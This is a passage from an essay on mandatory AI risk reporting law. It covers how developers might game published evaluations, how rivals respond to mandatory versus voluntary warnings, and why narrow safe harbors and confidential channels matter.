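Companies may also change their practices to get better results to report. Farina and colleagues mention research finding that public report cards for heart surgery led hospitals and surgeons to avoid high-risk patients and left sicker patients worse off. AI developers who must publish every result could similarly choose evaluations they expect their models to pass. A reporting law therefore needs to specify some of the testing, or let an auditor do so.

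In Ding's model, rivals also react more strongly to mandatory warnings than to voluntary ones. A competitor partly discounts a voluntary warning because it knows that the most advanced labs tend to keep quiet, but it doesn't discount a mandatory one. Where it would only sometimes speed up after a voluntary warning, it would always do so after a mandatory one. Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce how often each public warning leads a rival to speed up. But the public learns less from what companies report in private.

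Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favored a mixed arrangement, in which companies share general findings widely and give sensitive details to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested safe harbors, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report. Safe harbors would help with the two companies at the start, but only if legislators drew the protection narrowly. It makes sense to promise a company that an honest report of a worrying result will not itself be grounds for a penalty, but protecting misleading reports too would let companies go back to telling half-truths.

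None of this applies to interviews and blog posts, where companies can still choose silence. If an executive stops telling interviewers that her company's models are safe, people who can read a full report lose very little. They lose more if she stops saying that the latest test results frightened her, because official reports seldom reveal how worried their authors are. If a prosecutor treated such a remark as misleading because the danger later proved smaller than the executive feared, other executives would have good reason to keep their worries to themselves.
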